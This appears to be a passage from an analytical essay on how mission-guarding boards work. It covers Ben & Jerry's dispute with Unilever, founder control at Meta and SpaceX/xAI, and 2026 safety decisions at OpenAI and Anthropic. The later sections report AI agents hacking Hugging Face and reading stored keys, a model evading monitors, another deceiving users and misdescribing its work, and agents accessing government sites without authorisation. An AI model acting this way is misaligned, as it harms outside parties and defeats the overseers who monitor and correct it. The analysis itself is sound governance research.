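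On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's agreement when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had wanted to say nothing about staying in Israel, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay "through a different arrangement". The board disowned the statement to NBC the same day.

At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, under laws against boycotting Israel. Politicians criticised the company, and customers and investors sued it. The directors had wanted to stop some of Zinger's sales. Unilever ended the dispute with him in June 2022 by making him an owner instead of a licensee, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

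The board sued the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to give $5 million to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably refuse her choices. Unilever also agreed to support Palestinian almond farmers, and a later amendment set this support at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

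### From the settlement to an empty board

Unilever rejected the first two organisations Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking its calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. It later amended the complaint to accuse Unilever of also blocking its criticism of Donald Trump.

The chief executive, David Stever, left in 2025. The directors say Unilever removed him for cooperating with them and did not consult them in good faith first. If so, Unilever punished him for cooperation it had agreed to in the 2022 settlement, which made working with the board one of the measures of his performance. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says he resigned voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

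In June 2025, Unilever stopped its payments of about $5 million a year to the foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight. Greenfield resigned from Ben and Jerry's in September. In a letter quoted in Fortune (2025), he wrote that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated "in perpetuity" was gone.

In December Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which immediately made Mittal and two others ineligible. The new bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board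 members had left and that the two who remained were linked to the parent company.

The former directors argue that imposing a term limit in this way amounts to removal, which the agreement forbids. Magnum told Reuters that the changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*).

In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the claims and part of an eighth, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf. The plaintiffs had warned that this reading would leave enforcement of the board's rights to "Unilever's self-policing", because the parent chooses who runs the company. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Food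 Online's report, unless only two particular directors had the power to sue.

Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that claims about control of the company and unpaid money are still going ahead. Days after the ruling, the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen says nobody had the authority to appoint them, and none of the old Class I directors was left to vote. A spokeswoman replied that Magnum had no part in the choice, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. The company says in *Ben & Jerry's Welcomes Three Independent Directors to Its Unique Board* (2026) that the three have spent their careers in civil rights and social justice, so the board still has activists on it, though they know how their predecessors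 left.

The brand also still takes public stands. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson lists recent ones on immigration enforcement and voting rights, and an ice cream campaign called "Fudge Fascism". Cohen nonetheless thinks Magnum is destroying the brand. He and Greenfield have discussed a buyout that would give employees a stake, but Magnum says the company is not for sale, according to Dnews' *Ben & Jerry’s*.

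### Why Fried and Reiter want guardians to be removable

Fried and Reiter begin with the difficulty of judging a guardian's work. Investors can pay directors for raising profits and replace those who fail. Benefit to society has no agreed measure, so no contract can reward a guardian for producing it. Guardians also lose little when investors lose money, and they answer only to one another.

Most critics conclude that such guardians will do too little, because everyone around them wants growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes this argument. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but think guardians may also do too much. People who lose nothing from a decision can make one that ruins others, and may care more about taking a stand than about whether it works. Those who do stand to lose will look for a way around the decision. Investors can then lose money while the mission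 also ends up worse off, an outcome Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

They find that the outcome was bad for both investors and the mission at the two companies, where investors could not remove the directors guarding the mission. At Ben & Jerry's, the attempt to stop sales made them permanent. At OpenAI, the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman put investors' money at risk and left him in charge, and several researchers concerned with safety later left.

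It follows that investors need a way to remove guardians, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They admit that it has a price, because guardians who fear dismissal will fight less hard for the mission. They also say that they do not know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were removable. Their advice is therefore mainly for people deciding whether to buy shares. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

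They rate OpenAI as still exposed on this test, because the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors and the other shareholders' right to remove company directors has "little bite". They think Anthropic is much less likely to suffer the same kind of collapse, because a large enough majority of shareholders can end its Trust. Fried told Gioino that he expects Anthropic's guardians to back down if investors strongly object, though he accepts that nobody has tested this.

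This rating overstates the investors' power. When the paper appeared, they could hardly have ended the Trust without the founders, and since the stock market listing it has been unclear who can overrule the Trust. If founders and employees have that power, an investor who buys Anthropic's shares for the protection Fried and Reiter describe may not get that protection.

### How much an ice cream company can show

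The harm to Unilever was real, but its size is uncertain. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement. They acknowledge that it had also just published disappointing results, and the headline they cite links the fall to commodity prices. By Gioino's count, the state pension funds held almost $1 billion of Unilever, when the company was worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in 2022, but the Reuters headline in their footnote mentions a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. That investor, Nelson Peltz, had told Jope to end the boycott, so the boycott may have contributed to his departure.

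If the boycott caused even 4% of the $10 billion fall, it cost Unilever's shareholders more than the $326 million their company had paid for Ben & Jerry's. This supports Fried and Reiter's complaint about unlimited costs. But the complaint depends on a subsidiary's board being able to damage a much larger parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, so their directors' mistakes first harm the company they govern.

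The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim is also too strong. Zinger was selling in the settlements before they acted and would probably have continued if they had done nothing. Their failure made his position permanent, a real loss by their own standards. But they also won a promise of at least $20 million over ten years for Palestinian farmers, although they say Unilever has not paid all that it owes. Fried and Reiter treat that money as a cost to Unilever, though the directors would surely see it as part of the mission.

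Two years before the paper, *Social Mission Impossible* (Washington University Law Review, 2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that the danger is an unchecked parent with different motives, and that a sole shareholder should owe duties to a subsidiary with a social purpose. Events fit this reading rather well. The parent chose the chief executive, sold the disputed business, cut the foundation's funding and rewrote the rules on who could be a director. Since the parent could do all this, the directors were less insulated than Fried and Reiter suggest. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the new rules is in dispute, and that both sides behaved for more than four years as if nobody could remove the directors. That is a fair answer about the damage of 2021, but it does not explain why the directors lost.

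What the mission covers matters more for AI. Ben & Jerry's listed priorities such as sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter argue that a stand on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside it, while the directors said they were protecting the brand's integrity. An AI developer's board that delays a model for three months of safety tests does not face this difficulty, because the danger comes from the product itself. A board that cited "the benefit of all humanity" to intervene in an election or a war would be much closer to the Ben & Jerry's case.

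Wrongly removing a board that guards a mission can also do more harm at an AI developer than at an ice cream company. If Magnum was wrong to push out Mittal and her colleagues, the public has lost some corporate activism, whereas people outside an AI company may be hurt before anyone can correct the error if investors wrongly remove a board that is holding back a dangerous model. The power to remove the board therefore serves an ice cream company's owner better than it serves the public exposed to an AI developer's models.

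Three companies are also a very small sample from which to derive a rule. One of the two failures came after 21 years, and in the other, WilmerHale found that safety concerns had not prompted the dismissal. Gioino notes that Sutskever and Murati gave their new companies no guardians. This fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that few founders will choose guardians, but it is evidence only of what founders prefer.

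The comparison is most useful for showing that both boards had authority over a company but not over everything that made it valuable. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger, and Microsoft could offer to hire OpenAI's staff, so the work could continue elsewhere despite the board's objection. Guardians of an AI model would be in the same position if a partner already had the right to use the model.

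Ben & Jerry's directors had a clause against removal, but Magnum got rid of three of them with a term limit that made them ineligible to serve. A clause that protects directors or trustees from dismissal therefore needs another that stops their opponents from changing the eligibility rules.

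## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: control by a parent or a founder

Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and has since absorbed it as Google DeepMind. Like Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind negotiated for an independent board before joining a much larger company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all lack a separate body to guard a safety mission. Google's parent, Alphabet, controls Google DeepMind, while Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control Meta and xAI, respectively, through shares with extra votes. All three developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are the natural comparison for judging what a nonprofit or a trust adds.

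### DeepMind's attempts at independence

9to5Google, drawing on an article in the magazine *1843*, reported that DeepMind and Google signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The board members' names were secret, but DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, were rumoured to be among them.

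9to5Google considered this solid legal backing for DeepMind, but outsiders cannot check because neither company has published the contract. The board's control of AGI would also not have helped in a dispute about an ordinary product. Somebody would first have had to decide that a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong incentive to deny that a valuable new system did.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for a more independent legal form, evidently because they wanted more protection. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, as Singh reports in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021. Fudzilla reports that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review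 DeepMind's work. Suleyman was on the board, but he had already left DeepMind for Google.

Alphabet could refuse because it owned DeepMind and supplied its money and computing power. The founders could have declined to sell in 2014, but by 2021 they had little to bargain with except the threat of leaving.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to compete with OpenAI. If the old agreement is still in force, the merger has made it harder to apply, since people from both groups now work on the same models. After the talks on independence ended, DeepMind (2022) still gave its mission as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity" in its accounts for 2021. It also listed research services for other companies in its corporate group among its activities.

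As of 2025, Google DeepMind had two internal safety bodies. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed projects against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under Legg dealt with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Employees led both, so the councils could warn the executives but would have struggled to overrule them.

Hassabis runs a division of Google, so Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, can dismiss him without asking a separate DeepMind board. Alphabet's board could dismiss Pichai, and Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes that elect that board. If Hassabis wanted the three-month delay that costs $1 billion, he would need Pichai's support. His best protection is that his researchers might follow him to a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman. But Alphabet has its own data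 centres and chips, so no outside supplier could pressure it the way Microsoft could pressure OpenAI.

### Zuckerberg's votes at Meta

Meta's board has the formal power to dismiss Zuckerberg. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the executive officers serve at the board's discretion, and eleven of the twelve directors who stood for election in May 2026 were independent. If all twelve attended, seven votes would be enough to dismiss him.

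Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg controls 99.8% of Class B. In April 2026 he had 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8%, with only about 14% of all shares. That majority lets him elect every director each year and, unless Meta's charter provides otherwise, remove directors in writing without waiting for a meeting. If seven directors dismissed him, he could remove all seven the next day and elect others who would reappoint him.

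Meta therefore has a managerial board in form, since its directors answer only to the shareholders. But the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, so the directors cannot effectively use their main power against him. They can still question him, advise him or resign publicly.

Shareholder proposals depend on the same votes. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that shareholders rejected all ten shareholder proposals on 27 May 2026, including several on AI and child safety. The last column of the table below is an estimate that excludes Zuckerberg's votes, assuming he cast them all against each proposal, as the board recommended.

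| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on antisemitism and hate | 7% | 21% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

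Zuckerberg's votes defeated the two proposals on voting. The proposals on AI and child safety would have failed even without his votes, because most other investors also opposed them. The low support may understate investors' concern, since some may have thought it pointless to vote against the founder. But most investors other than Zuckerberg voted for equal voting rights, though that proposal had no better chance of passing. Shareholder proposals of this kind are also normally requests, which a board may decline even if a majority supports them.

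Supporters of the proposal on hate calculated that a similar proposal won more than 46% of the vote in 2025, excluding Zuckerberg's votes. Their calculation appears in a filing from ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. If that figure and the estimate above are both right, support fell by more than half in a year. Meta could settle such questions by publishing the vote count for each class of share. Another ICCR filing, which supports publishing these counts, quotes Meta's own warning to investors that its founder's control limits their influence.

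Zuckerberg's votes matter more directly in the election of directors. If he voted for every candidate, shareholders with about 55% of the other votes withheld support from John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, who still kept his seat.

### xAI drops its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outside assessment of its progress and a public report every year.

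xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by 9 May 2024 without announcing it, Cryptopolitan reported in *xAI quietly drops public accountability tag* (2025). Musk was suing OpenAI over its mission at the time, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

The change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a PBC, and Musk's lawyer called it one in a court filing against OpenAI. The news came out that August, when CNBC reported on company records found by the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. A Dailymotion summary of CNBC's story adds that xAI never published an impact report. This is limited evidence of neglect, because xAI was a PBC for less than a year and a half and at most one annual report would have been due.

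A PBC's purpose can be changed like any other clause in its charter, so a founder who controls the board and most of the votes can remove it. xAI had nobody above it who could refuse such a change. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic depend on people outside management who can, namely the OpenAI Foundation and the directors elected by Anthropic's Trust.

The amendment removed a possible ground for shareholder complaints and the public's prospect of a yearly report. It does not prove that xAI became less careful, because directors of a benefit corporation have so much discretion that the same people could have run the company the same way before and after the change.

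xAI merged with Musk's social media company X on 28 March 2025 and did not restore its benefit status. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the combined business in February 2026 and went public later that year. Control of xAI therefore now depends on the votes at SpaceX. When SpaceX filed for its listing on 20 May, Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026).

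Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, or from the board, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*. Unlike Meta's directors, who could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg and leave him to replace them publicly, SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. This protection lasts as long as Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which a rule on share sales makes likely. Class B shares that other insiders sell lose their extra votes unless Musk is the buyer, as Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) explains.

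Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, who are responsible for public pension funds in New York and California, objected before the listing. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, they call the structure more restrictive than those of Meta and Alphabet, because Musk could be removed only if he voted for it. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has also claimed the exemption for controlled companies, so it does not need a majority of independent directors.

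Shareholders have few other remedies, partly because SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, shareholders there need 3% of the shares to sue. At the $1.75 trillion valuation expected before the listing, that is more than $50 billion of stock, compared with the $2 million needed at a listed PBC in Delaware. According to Infostart's *Csak Elon Musk tudja kirúgni Elon Muskot* (2026), a SpaceX shareholder needs $1 million of stock, or 3%, to put a proposal to a meeting, and must take disputes to private arbitration.

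### Whether founder control is worse for safety

A founder with most of the votes can ignore both a cautious board and impatient investors. In the example of the three-month delay, shareholders end up $800 million worse off on average. If Meta were the developer, Zuckerberg's part of that loss would be about $110 million. He could order the delay anyway, and no investor could replace him for it. He could also replace directors who wanted a delay he opposed, and release the model.

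Supporters of founder control usually argue that it lets founders pursue a long-term vision, while critics say it makes them less accountable, as Fortune (2026) noted when SpaceX was considering its share structure. Meta's board made the long-term argument in response to the proposal for equal votes. Some financial evidence supports it. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those that listed with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders who can insist on extra votes tend to be those whose companies investors most want to own, so the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns. Share prices also don't reflect most of the harm a company does to other people.

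The clearest evidence against founder control comes from Meta. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times. A board that Zuckerberg could not replace might have listened to them sooner. But three months before the settlement, investors other than Zuckerberg cast roughly nine-tenths of their votes against the proposal on child safety and pay. Because the proposal concerned bonuses, an investor could care about children and still vote against it. Still, the vote gives little reason to think that directors chosen by those investors would have pushed Meta much harder.

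By contrast, Anthropic's decision not to develop image and video generation is consistent with the idea that founders will give up revenue for a mission. The company considers these products commercially attractive but chose to use its computing power for research and safety instead. The decision may simply have been good business, since it let the company concentrate on its strongest products. The founders led Anthropic at the time but did not yet have their 50.1% vote, so the example does not show that they needed special shares to make this choice.

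DeepMind is a better case for giving founders votes. Its leaders wanted a structure that partly separated their technology from a profit-seeking owner, and they failed because the owner had all the votes. With a special share like the one Anthropic's founders hold, they could have insisted on it. But Google might then have refused to buy the laboratory, or paid much less for it. No one knows whether an independent DeepMind would have been more careful, since it would have needed to raise money elsewhere, as OpenAI did.

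None of this shows that founder-controlled developers are less careful on average, because there are too few of them and the founders differ in too many other ways. The stronger argument against founder control is that nobody inside the company can overrule a founder who misjudges a risk or changes his mind about the mission, as Musk apparently did about xAI's legal form. Musk has accepted this argument himself. Mint recalls him saying of Tesla, where he has far fewer votes, that he should not have so much control that he could not be "thrown out if I go crazy". Anthropic's arrangement carries less of this risk than SpaceX's, because no single founder directs the 50.1% and the Trust elects most of the board.

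Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. If the requirement were extended to companies like Meta and SpaceX, some of their directors would have a clear duty to ask about dangerous models. But Zuckerberg or Musk could still replace any committee member who asked too insistently, so the law would also have to protect members from removal by the controlling shareholder.

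## Safety decisions of 2026 and who took them

Between February and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took several decisions in which safety conflicted with revenue or speed, and most of them favoured safety. The companies announced nearly all of them through executives or in unsigned posts, so the role of directors and trustees is mostly unknown.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Commercial effect | Known part of the board or trustees |
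|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Avoids the cost of a future pause | The policy required the board's approval; no vote is public |
| Spring | Anthropic limits the release of Claude Mythos Preview | Lost sales, amount unknown | Trustees reportedly encouraged it |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training and internal testing | Two weeks without some training, longer for its largest run | The Safety and Security Committee received briefings |
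| Summer | Anthropic pauses some higher-risk training | Several weeks of that work | Unknown |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | Delay with no fixed end | Unknown |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | A launch planned for October | Unknown |

In each case, the company's board could have reversed the executives' decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could have demanded more caution, but it has no power to order a launch. Anthropic's trustees could have advised the company or replaced some of its directors. As far as is publicly known, no investor objected to any of the six decisions.

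### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out its rules for testing and securing dangerous models. From 2023, the policy included a promise not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

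The case for the change is that a developer who stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had already warned about this kind of reasoning. It found that several developers measured their risks against those of competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

Suppose other companies' models already create a 2% chance of a disaster, and a new Claude model would raise it to 2.1%. The overall risk may be intolerable even though the marginal risk that Anthropic adds, 0.1 percentage points, looks small. A developer that considers only marginal risk can nearly always justify continuing, and so can each of its rivals.

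Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish both figures, or at least its assessment of both, in regular Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company can use these reports to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to proceed that rests partly on marginal risk. The policy that dropped the pledge therefore also gave the trustees an approval power they do not have under the certificate of incorporation. They hold that power only as long as the policy provides for it, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

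Under the earlier policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, so the directors presumably approved version 3.0. Neither their votes nor the trustees' advice is public. The Trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board.

Anthropic's Trust was created to guard the mission, but it did not keep one of the company's best-known safety promises in place. That was a failure of the structure only if the trustees or their directors opposed the change and lost, or wanted to oppose it and did not dare. If they agreed that pausing unilaterally was pointless, the structure worked as its designers intended, and the objection is to the trustees' judgment. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the Trust's advice.

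In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, the document OpenAI uses to decide when a model is safe to release. The Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development when a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, and it covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. The new framework has no commitment to stop development and largely leaves out internal models.

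The older framework is still in force, but OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new one, so it has less reason to keep promises that appear only in the old one. Even these penalties are small, at most $1 million per violation, or a thousandth of the cost of the three-month delay in the earlier example. It is unknown who at OpenAI approved the newer, narrower framework.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

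In the spring, Anthropic gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The company gave up sales by doing so, though it could still sell its other models.

Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release, the closest thing to a recorded act by the Trust on a particular model. This suggests at least that they heard about the model in time to give an opinion. But the managers may already have planned a limited release, so the advice is much weaker evidence of the Trust's influence than if they had first wanted to sell the model to everyone.

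### Decisions below the board before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's most consequential safety decisions of 2026 may have been ones that no director saw. In its September review, Not For Private Gain reconstructs them from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by AI agents linked it to an internal test of hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that weekend.

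Each step seems to fall under the mission-only rule, but employees took these steps under time pressure, possibly without the Safety and Security Committee's knowledge. OpenAI put most of its monitoring effort into work it considered riskier, and its automated monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The committee can halt a release, but it had little chance of stopping an experiment that the people running it thought was under control.

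### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning of its latest models intended for release, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

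Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, gave OpenAI a second reason for caution. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

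OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the security work caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research, but gives no sum. It does report that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI buys hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, so this is a real sacrifice, even if it applies to only part of the total.

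In its first account of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and that staff regularly briefed the committee on the new controls and their effect on research. The committee therefore knew how the two-week pause was affecting research, but no public evidence shows whether it asked for the pause, approved it or was only told about it. OpenAI's August description of the pause mentioned neither the committee nor either board.

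### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two days earlier, it had classed Astra as the first of its models to reach the critical level for hacking. This decision was harder than the pauses because the evidence was mixed.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

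OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Not For Private Gain adds that the Preparedness Framework planned for an update that would set out the safeguards for critical-level models before any model reached that level. OpenAI had announced an update but not finished it, so it was devising the safeguards for Astra as it went along.

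A board could reasonably have accepted this evidence or asked for another month of tests. OpenAI has not published what the Safety and Security Committee concluded. Kolter has spoken of the committee's "final review" of models, so it presumably reviewed this one. Christiano joined the committee six days after the launch.

In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release (Fortune, 2025). At the trial in May, besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many other occasions when the committee's requests for more information or data before its final review also delayed models. He did not name the models or give dates, so there is no way to match any of these delays to a known release.

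The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A director can ask for another set of test results without accusing anyone of recklessness, and an executive can comply without losing face. An executive who expects only a short wait also has little reason to resist.

### Anthropic pauses some training

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to disagree about whether to slow down. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities advanced faster than safety. Anthropic had said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles and notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

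The contrast was smaller than it looked. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had its own reasons for concern because Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. The disclosure is compatible with the earlier statement, since a company can stop some kinds of training while continuing work on its best models, but a reader of the earlier statement would hardly have guessed that this had happened.

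The board's and the Trust's roles in this pause are unknown. The 186-page report concluded that no pause was needed. If that conclusion relied partly on marginal risk, the February policy required the board and the trustees to approve it. The trustees would then have formally decided whether Anthropic should carry on, at a time when one of their four board seats was vacant.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

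In the week before 28 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. In some cases, the agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessors at persisting with difficult tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it described its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports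 that in testing the model was also more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

The cost of this decision depends partly on whether OpenAI ever releases the model. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) calls the decision a delay, whereas Stanciuc reports that OpenAI will work on making its next models safer instead of shipping this one. Either way, customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, so OpenAI was holding back an update to a new product, which is much cheaper than holding back the product itself.

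Beaumont attributes the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. So staff seem to have pressed for caution, and the executives listened. Only Jain spoke for the company in these reports. The committee had the power to stop the launch. It may have used that power, perhaps by asking for the results that the model failed to deliver, but nobody has said so.

### Reasons for caution that had nothing to do with boards

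Even a company with no safety mission would have had good reasons to pause work in July and fix the problem. OpenAI's agents had broken into another business, which had reported the attack to the police. The agents had also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of the company's stored passwords and keys.

OpenAI had outside reasons for caution in September too. It was preparing a stock market listing, and it announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Altman had also just endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, so even a cautious board may have had no reason to overrule him.

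The board structure deserves credit for these decisions only in cases where directors stopped executives who wanted to go ahead. The committee's two formal requests may be such cases, but the executives did not resist and might have waited anyway.

A committee's influence can also be hard to see because it can affect decisions before the committee reviews them. If managers at OpenAI know that Kolter will ask for honesty tests, they may run the tests first and drop a model that fails, so the committee never has to refuse anything. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that explanation quite well, but it fits equally well with a safety team having persuaded its managers without the board's help. Minutes of the committee's meetings would distinguish the two explanations, and OpenAI could publish at least a summary without revealing much about its models.

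### What staff asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking for means to slow development. OpenAI's staff had used a letter in November 2023 to force the board to reinstate its chief executive. The new letter is evidence that staff can also push for caution. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory that employees with shares will push a company towards profit.

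It is less certain to help a particular board. The signatories worked for different companies, and asking for the means to slow down is a more modest request than asking an employer to stop. An engineer could want the whole industry to slow down but oppose a pause at her own company, for much the same reason that Anthropic gave up its pledge. She would lose money, and her team would fall behind rivals that carried on. A board that wanted to delay a model unilaterally could not assume that she would support it.

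Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in September that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and argued that the leading developers were not doing enough.

The clearest opposition came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies chips the developers depend on. In an interview with CBS News, he dismissed warnings about human extinction as "doomsday narratives". He did not object to any particular pause, and there is no sign that Nvidia put pressure on a board. But Nvidia has also been a shareholder in Anthropic since November, so Huang's opinion could matter in a longer slowdown.

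### The White House accord

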